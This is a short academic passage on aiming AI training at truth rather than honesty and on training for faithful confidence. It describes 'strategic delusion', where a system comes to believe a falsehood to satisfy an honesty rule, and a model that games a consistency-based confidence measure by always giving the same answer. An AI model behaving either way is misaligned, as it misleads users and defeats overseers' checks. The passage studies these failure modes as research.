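Evans and colleagues give a practical argument for aiming at truth instead of honesty. Anyone with the right answers can check whether a statement is true, while checking honesty requires a way to identify what the system believes. A system that gains from stating a falsehood can also satisfy a rule that demands only honesty by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Training for faithful confidence has a similar weakness. If internal uncertainty is measured by how often a model's sampled answers agree, the model can state 100% confidence and count as faithful by giving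 the same answer every time, right or wrong. The smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration in Liu and colleagues' training discourage this.

Xi and colleagues point out that people may trust a well-calibrated model more readily, so the errors it still makes with high confidence could do more harm than the same errors from a visibly overconfident model.
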